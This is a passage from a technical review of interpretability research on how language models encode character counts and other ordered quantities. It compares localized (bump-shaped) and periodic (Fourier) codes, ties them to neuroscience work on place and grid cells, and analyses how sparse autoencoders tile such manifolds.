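Most of these models have a compact curve for the count, as Claude does, but the details differ. The best layer is never one of the first two, and three dimensions are usually enough, whereas Claude's curve needs six. In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters. The lines were never longer than 150 characters, so each count had its own angle and the turn is not evidence of a repeating code.

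Public SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 contained latents with a single peak. Among the 20 latents that varied most with the count, the peaks were spread over almost the whole line, although the tuning was less clean in GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not show that the models use this information.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) deleted the three main directions of the curve at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's line breaks became much less accurate. Deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

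Llama relies on the curve to break lines, but making the curve cleaner improves its line breaks only slightly. On widths of up to 300 characters, its line breaks were off by an average of 13.5 characters. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the first six layers to bring the count vectors closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on newlines. The error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error was still 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from other effects of the training.

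Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model, has a counterpart to boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it for sentences with a fixed number of words and found three heads in layer 18 that read the requested length while the model writes. One head's output is largest fairly early in the sentence, another's grows from the middle, and the third's peaks at the end.

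The same heads work when a prompt only implies the length, for example by containing several random strings of equal length. The mark that closes each string then carries the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the vectors at the closing marks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the next string at about the shorter length.

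In these heads, the keys for the target length and the queries for the current position lie on similar curves. In two of the heads, the curves match best where the position roughly equals the target length, and in the third the match is somewhat skewed. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the Claude study, so this confirmation is not fully independent, but the model and tasks are different.

### Brackets, tables and magnitudes

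It is less clear whether other ordered quantities have the same kind of code. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, examined two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, testing the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table entry, and the order of magnitude of a number.

The paper reports that bracket depth and table column are represented along one-dimensional curves, which SAE latents cover like place cells. The representation of indentation needed two or three dimensions, while that of magnitude needed four or five and had no clear order. Up to 12 of the 20 latents that varied most with magnitude had a pronounced peak, but their tuning curves were erratic.

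The bracket result only weakly supports a localized code. The average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only the vector for depth 0 clearly differed, so the curve may mostly reflect the difference between text outside brackets and text inside them. The three latents shown as examples respond to depth 0, to increasing depth and to the greatest depth, so none of them is tuned to an intermediate depth. A probe for depth scored at least 99% on its training examples but only 53% to 57% on new ones.

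For both bracket depth and table column, more than 90% of the variance was in one dimension, so the averages lay close to a straight line. Claude's curve, in contrast, bends through six dimensions.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a token by itself reveals the value, and that messier structures appear when the model has to combine information from several positions. The character count in Claude does not fit this explanation, because it has a clean curve even though it depends on every token since the last newline.

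They also measured how much each head's query matrix rearranges the average vectors. For indentation, the strongest rearrangement in Qwen3 was two to four times as large as the strongest in the Gemma models, and it preserved the order of the levels. Qwen3's heads also rearranged the magnitudes strongly but did not preserve their order. This measure leaves out the key matrix, so it cannot show whether a head lines up two curves at an offset, as boundary heads do.

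### Peaked neurons in Gemma 3 4B

The latents' localized tuning in these studies could still come from the dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoder latents with MLP neurons in Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a large set of sparsely active latents. A transcoder latent can be a near copy of a neuron, with similar input and output weights.

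Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* at line widths from 30 to 80 characters and plotted tuning curves for neurons and latents. For seven of the eight latents with the cleanest peaks at layer 20, they found a single neuron that peaks at the same position with a similar width. Six of these seven pairs also had similar weights. The eighth latent had a less sharp peak and no neuron with matching weights.

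The neurons are part of Gemma itself, and the transcoder's training did not shape them, so the model's localized tuning for line position exists independently of any dictionary. The neurons that Llama uses for addition are active at regular intervals along the number scale. MLP neurons can therefore take part in either periodic or localized codes.

The sample is only eight latents, which Shabalin and Piotrowski chose for their clean peaks. Across all layers, 142 latents passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 of them had weights similar to a neuron's. Many of the others may not be position latents, since the test accepted any tuning curve with a single bump. The neurons' tuning curves counted a neuron only when it was among the 32 most active at a token, which may make the peaks look sharper than they are. The lines had at most 80 characters, which is too short to rule out that a neuron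 responds again at later positions.

The transcoder also adds some divisions that are not in the model. One neuron at layer 21 has two matching latents, whose tuning curves are shifted relative to the neuron's. Counting latents can therefore overstate how finely the model divides the line.

The peaked neurons also appear late in the model, with matching latents starting at layer 18. The average vectors form a smooth spiral only from about layer 18 to layer 22. But interventions on the count subspace have their strongest effect in layers 0 to 5, where the average vectors look more like a line with its far end compressed. Removing peaked neurons in the later layers only slightly reduces the accuracy of newline predictions.

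The late spiral is consistent with the results of Sinii and Balagansky's probe, which worked best at layer 18 in this model but explained only 49% of the variation there. Gemma 3 models still predict 64% to 75% of newlines correctly, so the model probably relies mostly on an earlier form of the count. Nobody has yet shown whether that form is localized.

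## When one code can be rewritten as the other

Ten latents, each tuned to a limited range of counts, closely reproduce the curve that represents the character count in Claude, but so do a few sine and cosine waves. These descriptions can both be right, because bumps can be written as sums of waves and vice versa. It is harder to say what distinguishes a code that really uses several periods from a localized code rewritten as waves.

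### From bumps to waves

Take 100 positions on a ring, so that position 99 lies next to position 0. Suppose a localized code represents them, with the similarity kernel

K(Δ) = exp(−Δ²/50)

where Δ is the distance the shorter way around. This is a bell curve of width 5. The similarity is 1 for identical positions, 0.61 at a distance of 5, 0.14 at 10, and practically zero from 20 onwards.

The similarities of all pairs form a 100 × 100 matrix. Because similarity depends only on distance, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant.

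Now multiply this matrix by a cosine wave of frequency k, meaning one that completes k cycles around the ring. The result at position i is

sum over Δ of K(Δ) · cos(2πk(i − Δ)/100)

Expanding the cosine gives one part with cos(2πkΔ/100) and another with sin(2πkΔ/100). The sine part cancels, because the kernel has the same value at Δ and −Δ. What remains is

F(k) · cos(2πki/100), with F(k) = sum over Δ of K(Δ) · cos(2πkΔ/100)

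This is the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector of the matrix and F(k) is its eigenvalue. The same holds for sine waves. The argument requires only that the kernel depend on distance alone, so any other such kernel has the same eigenvectors and differs only in the eigenvalues F(k).

PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes frequency 0, and then computes these eigenvectors. It therefore finds sines and cosines in any code with such a kernel. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result in physics. The principal components of a system on a regular lattice correspond to waves, and the eigenvalues come from a Fourier transform of the sampled states.

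For the bell curve of width 5, the strengths fall smoothly:

F(k)/F(0) = exp(−0.0493k²)

The strength is 0.95 at frequency 1, 0.29 at frequency 5 and 0.007 at frequency 10. Frequencies 0 to 10 hold 99.9% of the total strength and take up 21 dimensions, one for frequency 0 and two for each of the others.

A linear readout can therefore convert this code in either direction, because a weighted sum of the waves gives a bump at any position and a weighted sum of the bumps gives any of the waves. In practice, noise limits the conversion. With weights of the same size, a sum of bumps gives a wave of frequency 10 that is less than a tenth as strong as a wave of frequency 1. To recover the higher-frequency wave at full strength, the readout has to amplify the noise too.

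### Ringing

Claude's count curve lies mostly in six dimensions, far fewer than 21. Suppose the code on the ring has only five. The best approximation to the similarity matrix, in terms of squared error, keeps the five largest eigenvalues, which belong to frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Rescaled so that identical positions again have similarity 1, the kernel is

0.22 + 0.42 cos(2πΔ/100) + 0.36 cos(4πΔ/100)

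The central peak is now wider, falling to half its height at a distance of about 13 instead of 6. The similarity drops to −0.20 at a distance of 30 and rises again to 0.16 on the opposite side of the ring, although the original kernel is nearly zero at both distances. This ringing occurs because the missing high frequencies had cancelled the low ones away from the peak.

With nine dimensions, the dip moves in to a distance of about 18 and becomes shallower, reaching −0.10. The ripple spacing therefore depends on the code's number of dimensions and is not a period of the represented quantity.

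Gurnee and colleagues use the same construction, with 150 positions squeezed into five dimensions, to explain the ringing in Claude. The similarity between two counts is high when they are neighbours, becomes negative as they get further apart, and then becomes positive again. This ringing appears in the average vectors for the counts, the probe weights and the decoder directions of the latents. They also found it in Claude's representations of table rows and columns. From layer 0 to layer 3, the main peak for the character count becomes narrower and the secondary peaks become higher. These extra peaks do little harm in the boundary heads, because the softmax suppresses all but the best matches.

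Ringing can also arise without a Fourier construction. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, which other researchers have seen in representations of colours, dates and years.

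In the Fourier construction, a step around the ring rotates each pair of waves within its own plane, so dropping some of the planes leaves the rotation in the others unchanged. One matrix can therefore still shift the whole curve along itself, which is generally not possible with these simulated curves. Boundary heads depend on such a shift when they line up a character count with a slightly larger line width.

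Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested how well Fourier waves fit the count curve. The waves explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most variance possible. Some shortfall is expected because the tuning widens along the line, while the construction assumes constant width. The close fit helps explain how a matrix can shift the curve, but it does not show that Claude counts with several periods, because a smooth localized code would fit about as well.

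### Waves where nothing oscillates

Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity in recordings of brain activity. If signals are smooth and differ mainly by shifts in time or space, PCA produces oscillating components even when no signal oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) call this hallucinated structure in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, which discusses a paper by Shinn on the effect.

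The blogger Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random levels, repeated each one five times to make a list of 250 numbers, and generated 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts. The principal components of these copies were sine and cosine waves, although the original list was not periodic. The waves arose because the random shifts made the covariance between two positions depend almost entirely on the distance between them, so the covariance matrix was nearly circulant.

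Geneticists faced this problem earlier, when they used principal components to map how gene frequencies vary across continents. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed that wave-like patterns arise in the components whenever nearby populations are genetically more alike than distant ones. Some geneticists had interpreted similar patterns as traces of ancient migrations.

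A line of text has two ends, so its similarity matrix is not exactly circulant, but the components of a smooth code usually still look like waves. The first component makes about half a cycle along the line, the second a full cycle, and the third one and a half. They form looping curves called Lissajous figures when plotted against one another. So a code made entirely of single bumps can trace a twisting curve in its first three components, much as Claude's character count does.

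Even methods designed to find rotation can mislead. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, which looks for rotating patterns in neural activity, can find them in data that contain none. They conclude that any result of such a method is compatible with many possible realities.

### From waves to bumps

Similarities alone do not determine the tuning of individual units, so something else has to favour bump-shaped tuning curves. *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* (Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2018) shows that ruling out negative activity can be enough.

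*Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2019) describes networks that turn input vectors x into output vectors y while preserving the similarities between inputs as well as possible. If the outputs can be positive or negative, the best outputs are the leading principal components of the inputs. Any rotation of these outputs is equally good, so this objective favours neither waves nor bumps.

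With non-negative outputs, the network instead maximises

sum over all pairs of (x · x′ − α) · (y · y′)

subject to a limit on the length of each y. Pairs of inputs whose similarity exceeds the threshold α increase the sum if their outputs overlap. Pairs below the threshold reduce it. Since two non-negative vectors cannot have a negative dot product, the best arrangement for a dissimilar pair is to activate entirely different units. Each unit therefore ends up responding to a limited range of inputs.

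Sengupta and colleagues worked this out for inputs on a circle, which amount to a single Fourier feature, (cos θ, sin θ). The resulting tuning curves are truncated cosines:

A · max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ)

Here A sets the height, φ is the centre of the unit's range and ψ is half its width. The equations give ψ = 90° for α = 0, so each unit covers half the circle. Raising α to about two-thirds narrows the range to a quarter of the circle. The derivation assumes densely spaced points and gives only a necessary condition for the best solution, but simulations with a finite number of points produced the same curves.

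The units still covered the curve with overlapping ranges when the researchers bent the circle into the outline of a rabbit or spaced the points unevenly. Only strong clustering of the points changed this result, leaving each cluster with its own units. The method also worked on 100 images of a teapot seen from different angles, with 23,028 numbers per image. The units divided up the angles even though the network received only the images.

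A single ReLU neuron with a threshold can convert a Fourier feature into a truncated cosine, because cos(θ − φ) is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder has the same form as this neuron.

A unit that is localized on a circle need not be localized on the number line. For example, with a Fourier feature of period 10, a unit centred on 7 with ψ = 54° responds to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8 in every block of ten. A set of such units with different centres is a module, so the code is still periodic. The units form a localized code for the whole range only if that range spans no more than one period.

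Localized units are useful when a later stage needs different outputs for different parts of a curve. In *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds*, Genkin, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2019) gave a network points on two interlocking arcs that no straight line could separate. Forty units covered the arcs, and none responded to both. A single neuron taking input from these units then learned to tell the arcs apart using one labelled point on each.

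Localization can also arise without an explicit limit on the sign of the outputs or a penalty on activity. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, trained networks to distinguish inputs with short-range correlations from those with long-range ones. The inputs lay on a ring and had circulant covariance matrices, so PCA would have produced weights spread over the entire ring.

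In the trained networks, whether a neuron's weights became localized depended on properties of the inputs that the covariance does not capture. The weights formed a localized bump when most input values were close to +1 or −1, but did not become localized when the values followed a Gaussian distribution, even with a similar covariance.

### Place cells from grid cells, and the reverse

Theories of navigation use the same two conversions. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, write the response of a place cell centred on x′ as a weighted sum of the responses of grid-like units:

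A(x, x′) = sum over i of u_i(x′) · v_i(x)

Here v_i(x) is the response of unit i at position x, and u_i(x′) is the weight of its connection to the place cell. In the main model the weights cannot be negative, since the real connections from grid cells to place cells are excitatory.

In the reverse direction, the Fourier strengths show why the earlier models that compress place cell activity into grid patterns need place fields with an inhibitory surround. A plain bell curve is strongest at the lowest frequencies, so compression keeps the longest waves and discards the shorter ones that could form a lattice. Subtracting a second bell curve, twice as wide and half as high, from the curve of width 5 on the ring removes frequency 0 and weakens frequency 1. Frequency 3, with a period of 33, is then the strongest. On a surface, three waves with the same period and directions 120° apart combine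 into a triangular lattice.

Gao and colleagues obtain lattices from plain bell-shaped place fields by adding two requirements. First, each movement must change the code through a matrix that depends only on the movement, as in other theories of path integration. Second, a small step must change the code by the same amount in every direction. The lattices did not appear without the second requirement.

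The network had 192 units in 16 modules and learned positions in a simulated box one metre wide. On average, 73% of the units developed a clear triangular pattern. The lattice spacings clustered around values that differed by a factor of about 1.5, similar to the ratios in rats. The network could also navigate, with an average error below 0.01 cm over 500 steps if it repeatedly read its position from the place cells and re-encoded it. Without this correction, the average error was 1.9 cm.

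A linear readout can build a place field only if the grid code contains enough different frequencies. With just periods 100 and 10 at equal strength, a unit aimed at 37 would receive 2 at its target but 1.81 at 27 and 47. Giving the period-10 wave less weight lowers these false peaks but leaves little more than one broad wave. A ReLU with a threshold of 1.85 silences the unit everywhere except at 37. The margin is small, so noise would often activate the unit in the wrong place. The softmax in the navigating transformer of Whittington and colleagues similarly turns grid-like position encodings into place-like responses.

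### Smooth and gapped spectra

It is better to look for several periods in the similarity kernel than in the tuning of individual units, because rotating the axes does not change the kernel. The table compares five kernels on the ring of 100 positions. For each one, it gives the Fourier strength at three frequencies, relative to the kernel's strongest frequency, and the similarity at two distances.

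| Kernel | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Frequency 10 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, width 5 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Bell curve, width 2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Width 5 with inhibitory surround | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Width 5, squeezed into five dimensions | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Periods 100 and 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.90 |

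Only the last kernel has a gap in its spectrum, with all its strength at frequencies 1 and 10. Narrowing the bell curve from 5 to 2 strengthens frequency 10 considerably, but it also strengthens all the frequencies between 1 and 10. The inhibitory surround moves the strongest frequency from 0 to 3, but the spectrum still has a single smooth hump. Compressing the code into five dimensions removes all frequencies above 2.

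The last kernel is also the only one whose similarity recovers at a whole period, rising from about zero at a distance of 5 to 0.90 at a distance of 10. The squeezed code also has a high similarity at 10, but only because its main peak is so wide, and its similarity at 5 is even higher. A high similarity at 10 therefore indicates recovery only if it is higher than the similarity at 5.

A gapped spectrum, together with similarity that returns at whole periods, shows that a code has several scales, even if the individual units do not respond in smooth waves. For example, ten units that each respond to one last digit have strength only at frequency 10 and its multiples. Sinusoidal components alone are not enough to show that a code has several scales.

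The two signs are harder to read in real activations. Number vectors usually contain a linear component, which contributes to every frequency. The power of a straight ramp from 0 to 99 declines smoothly with frequency, and at frequency 10 it is about 1% of its value at frequency 1. The peaks of a periodic code have to stand out against this background. The tested range must also include several repetitions. The numbers 0 to 99 cover only one period of a component with period 100, so tests on them cannot show whether it repeats.

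The short periods in language models' number representations do not have this problem. Kadlčík and colleagues found a few strong frequencies in most number embeddings, which fits a gapped spectrum. GPT-J tends to miss sums by exactly 10, which suggests that its representations of numbers a whole period apart are very similar, whereas a smooth localized code would mostly confuse a number with its immediate neighbours.

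## How a sparse autoencoder splits up a periodic code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reconstruct every point on a circle from a few non-negative activations, and it can do this with very different numbers of latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a single circle of radius 1. In each SAE, the latents spread out around the circle, each firing on its own arc. SAEs with more latents had shorter arcs and slightly lower loss.

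The sparsity penalty explains the improvement. Four latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction if they point up, down, left and right. But a point midway between up and right needs an activation of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, to produce a vector of length 1, because each latent also pulls to the side. Latents that point closer to the target waste less activation in this way. With n evenly spaced latents, the smallest total activation that reproduces the circle exactly is on average

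tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The penalty is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.01 for 24, and it cannot fall below 1. A real ReLU encoder does not quite reach these values, but it follows the same trend. Non-negativity alone can favour tiling, and here the penalty also falls as the tiles get finer, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

### When tiling takes latents from rarer features

An SAE has a fixed number of latents to divide among everything the model represents. Michaud and colleagues describe its training as the problem of minimising

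p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where p is how often a feature occurs, n is the number of latents assigned to it, and L(n) is the remaining loss each time it occurs. Each additional latent should go wherever it reduces this sum the most.

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula above implies that going from 8 to 24 latents on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.0003 per added latent each time the circle occurs. A latent for an on-or-off feature that the SAE has missed lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. Finer tiling is therefore the better use of a latent only if the circle is more than about 3,000 times as common as the missing feature. Some features of text are that rare, so a large SAE could reach the point where finer tiling is the better use.

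Michaud and colleagues model the general case with two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller, most of the latents added as the SAE grows go to common manifolds. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because the loss on a single manifold fell slowly.

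It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of two public SAEs fire. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal −(1+α) under their formula, which would make α negative, and the problem would not arise. They also found few living latents with nearly identical directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, although fine tiling should produce many.

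Their best argument against the problem comes from another toy experiment, in which the points varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2. The SAEs stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that a narrow tile needs a high threshold. A latent that covers 45 degrees on either side of its centre at radius 1 never fires at radius 0.5, and covers 69 degrees at radius 2. Latents along the axes need no threshold, so they work at every radius.

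The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku can be used to test, on a real manifold, whether tiling absorbs spare capacity, in which case larger dictionaries should divide the count curve into ever shorter ranges. Gurnee and colleagues found the same count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, and they say that these latents tile the curve in a canonical way. Some latents split according to line width rather than into shorter ranges, and the search among 10 million latents found only ten for the count. This suggests that the number of tiles soon stops growing, at least for this curve. The count vectors also vary in length, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model's confidence in the count, so the second toy experiment is a fair comparison. However, they searched for latents with smooth tuning curves, which could miss rare latents with narrow ranges.

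### Three dictionaries for two circles

When a periodic code has several periods, the SAE can also treat the circles separately or together. For example, the numbers 0 to 99 can be represented by two Fourier features of equal strength, with periods 10 and 100. Each number is then a four-dimensional vector with a squared length of 2. The following comparison of three possible dictionaries is a calculation, not an experiment.

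The first dictionary has a latent for each direction along each of the four axes. The second has ten latents for the last digit and ten for the decade (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on). The third has one latent for every number.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active at once | Squared length lost | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | 8 | up to 4 | none | 2.54 |
| Last digits and decades | 20 | 2 | 1.6% | 1.98 |
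| Single numbers | 100 | 1 | none | 1.41 |

The loss in the middle row comes entirely from the decade latents. All numbers ending in 7 share one point on the period-10 circle, so a single direction represents them exactly. But the ten numbers in a decade span 32.4 degrees of the period-100 circle, and the latent's one direction can only point to the middle of this arc, 16.2 degrees from the numbers at either end. The average squared error is 0.032, or 1.6% of the squared length of 2.

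A TopK encoder that keeps two latents can use this dictionary. For every number, the correct decade latent scores at least 0.96 and the next one at most 0.94. The margin is narrow, so some noise could easily put 39 in the forties.

The dictionary's size and its sparsity limit rule out some of these options. With fewer than 20 latents to spare, only the axes fit. If only two latents may be active, the axes no longer work, and if only one may be active, every number needs its own latent. When several options are possible, the choice depends on how much each added latent lowers the loss. Suppose every active latent adds 0.1 to the loss. Going from 8 latents to 20 then lowers the average loss over the numbers by 0.012 per added latent, while going from 20 to 100 lowers it by only 0.0017 per added latent. A moderately large SAE would therefore tend to stop at last digits and decades and use its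 remaining latents elsewhere.

Common numbers are more likely to get their own latents. A separate latent for 37 helps only when 37 occurs. All else equal, it is worth having only if 37 is at least about seven times as common as the on-or-off feature that the latent could represent instead. Round numbers are more common in text, so an SAE might give the numbers 10, 50 and 100 their own latents, while 37 shares a last-digit latent with 17 and 87.

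All three dictionaries describe the same two circles, but their tuning curves are very different. An axis latent for period 10 responds to four or five consecutive digits in every block of ten, while a last-digit latent responds once in every block. A single-number latent responds to only one number, so these latents form a perfectly localized code even though the underlying vectors have no such localized structure.

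### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In one, subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point, as the axis latents do. The group should contain no more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which is two for a circle.

The other two are forms of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and rarely fires with its neighbours, as with the ten last-digit latents. In dilution, several redundant latents with overlapping ranges cover each patch, and there can be ten times as many latents in the group as there are dimensions. Dilution preserves the shape of the manifold, but you can't see it from any single latent or small group.

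They also prove that good reconstruction implies capture by k latents if those latents' decoder directions span the manifold's k dimensions and no two directions in the dictionary have a similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so the directions must be more than about 70 degrees apart. The result applies to an idealised encoder whose coefficients can have either sign. With non-negative activations, two latents can reach only part of a circle centred on the origin, and covering the whole circle takes at least three. An SAE can therefore exceed the strict size limit without being wasteful.

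To see which regime trained SAEs end up in, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They scaled the manifolds to the same average size and gave each a random orientation in a shared space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus very slight noise. They then trained TopK SAEs that kept between 3 and 25 active latents.

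Capture measures how well a manifold can be reconstructed from only the few latents whose directions explain it best. It was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE used the same latents for unrelated manifolds, and many more led to dilution. An optimum of four is puzzling because it leaves an average of one active latent per manifold, though most of these manifolds occupy two to four dimensions. Another measure, how cleanly latents group by manifold, was best at about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to what four manifolds should need.

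Real SAEs did not achieve compact capture. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analyzed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The test concepts included ages, temperatures, colours, weekdays and years. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond the manifold's number of dimensions, which they interpret as dilution. Non-negativity accounts for some of the extra latents, but probably not all of them.

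The types of SAE also divided the space differently. Around the weekday circle, TopK SAEs tended to separate the days by angle, while standard SAEs separated them with straight boundaries. Individual decoder directions matched poorly between SAEs, but the SAEs agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared only the activations on one manifold. The geometry is therefore more reproducible across SAEs than the latents that describe it.

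Amplifying a single tile therefore pushes the activation vector off the curve instead of along it. Labels for single latents are also unreliable. Sinii and Balagansky found that automatic descriptions of latents in open models often omitted the latents' role in counting characters.

### Last digits and decades in real dictionaries

In most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some latents fire on every tenth year and others carry information about the decade. This is the middle dictionary of the calculation. These SAEs allow about 64 to 256 active latents per token, but those latents must also encode everything else the model represents there, so only a few are available for the year.

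The tokenizer could explain part of this result more simply. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into the tokens 198 and 7, and Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, "The date is" followed by the year. A latent that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 may just respond to the token 7. Its tuning curve would be periodic either way, so the curve is weak evidence that the SAE has split up a Fourier feature. Three-digit numbers, which are single tokens in Llama, would be a better test.

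Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar split in how the model adds numbers. Some features (transcoder latents) respond to ranges of the addends or of the sum, and others respond to last digits. One last-digit feature is active when the addends end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. For example, in 36 + 59, the range features give the approximate size of the answer and the last-digit features narrow it down to 95.

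The 6-and-9 feature belongs to a kind of lookup table. Plotted against the two addends, its activity would form a square lattice of points spaced ten apart. A complete table would need 55 entries, one for every unordered pair of digits. With a Fourier feature of period 10, four products of sines and cosines are enough to compute the result for every pair. The dictionary therefore splits up the calculation as well as the representation, and we cannot tell from its features alone which of the two methods the model uses.

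### Regrouping the latents

When a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers have to find out which latents belong together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped latents by their decoder directions. In the simplest version of their method, two latents are linked if the similarity of their directions exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of latents is a cluster. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and looked for shapes that do not break down into independent one-dimensional parts.

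This approach relies on tiling, because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. A chain of links can therefore run around the whole circle even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. In the calculation above, neighbouring last-digit latents have a similarity of 0.81 and are perpendicular to all the decade latents, so a threshold of 0.7 would recover the two circles as separate clusters. The axis latents would form no cluster, since each is perpendicular or opposite to all the others. With one latent per number, the latent for 37 would be linked to those for 38 and 47, each with a similarity of 0.90, and both circles would end up in one cluster.

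In GPT-2 small, the method found clusters in which weekdays, months and years of the 20th century lay on circles in the right order. These three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 in an automatic test for irreducible shapes. In Mistral 7B, the method found such clusters for weekdays and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first reflected the strength of the signal, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

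Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral uses the weekday circle. They gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the day's representation to another point on the circle, replacing the rest of the vector with its average. This shifted the scores toward the new answer by 2.58 on their scale when they used a plane fitted directly to the layer-8 activations, and by 2.01 when they used the plane found from the SAE clusters. When they applied the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane shifted the scores by 2.32, while the fitted plane had practically no effect.

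So the SAE contained a usable description of the circle, even though no single latent represented it. The result does not extend to every model that has the circles. GPT-2 has both the weekday and month circles, but it answers only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that direction is the wrong criterion, because latents that capture a manifold may be perpendicular to one another, and distant tiles need not be similar either. They look at which latents fire together instead. Their method borrows the Ising model from physics, which describes many magnets that each point up or down and influence one another. Every latent becomes a variable s, equal to +1 when the latent is active and −1 when it is not. The probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

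exp( sum over pairs of J_ab · s_a · s_b + sum over latents of h_a · s_a )

The number h_a accounts for how often latent a fires overall. The coupling J_ab is positive if latents a and b tend to fire together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other, given the state of all the other latents. Conditioning on the other latents removes indirect correlations, such as those between two latents that both depend on a third. After fitting the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues search for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, then check whether each group's activity is low-dimensional.

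The signs of the couplings should also differ between the regimes. In capture, they are positive because all the latents fire together. In shattering, they are negative because each latent excludes the others, and in dilution they are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues summarise the signs by averaging them over all pairs of latents in a group, which gives a value between −1 and +1.

The average sign can mislead when a code has two periods, as with the ten last-digit latents and ten decade latents. Two last-digit latents never fire together, and neither do two decade latents, which gives 90 negative pairs. But most tokens in ordinary text are not numbers, and both kinds of latent need a number to be present, so each last-digit latent tends to fire together with the decade latents. That gives 100 positive pairs and an average sign of 0.05, so two neatly tiled circles count as dilution. Each circle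 would count as shattering only if the search first separated the latents into two groups of ten.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents on three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), using the three best latents for each manifold. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the manifolds most clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. However, nine latents are a small sample, and three latents from a whole circle may not be neighbours, whereas the clustering of Engels and colleagues depends on unbroken chains of neighbours.

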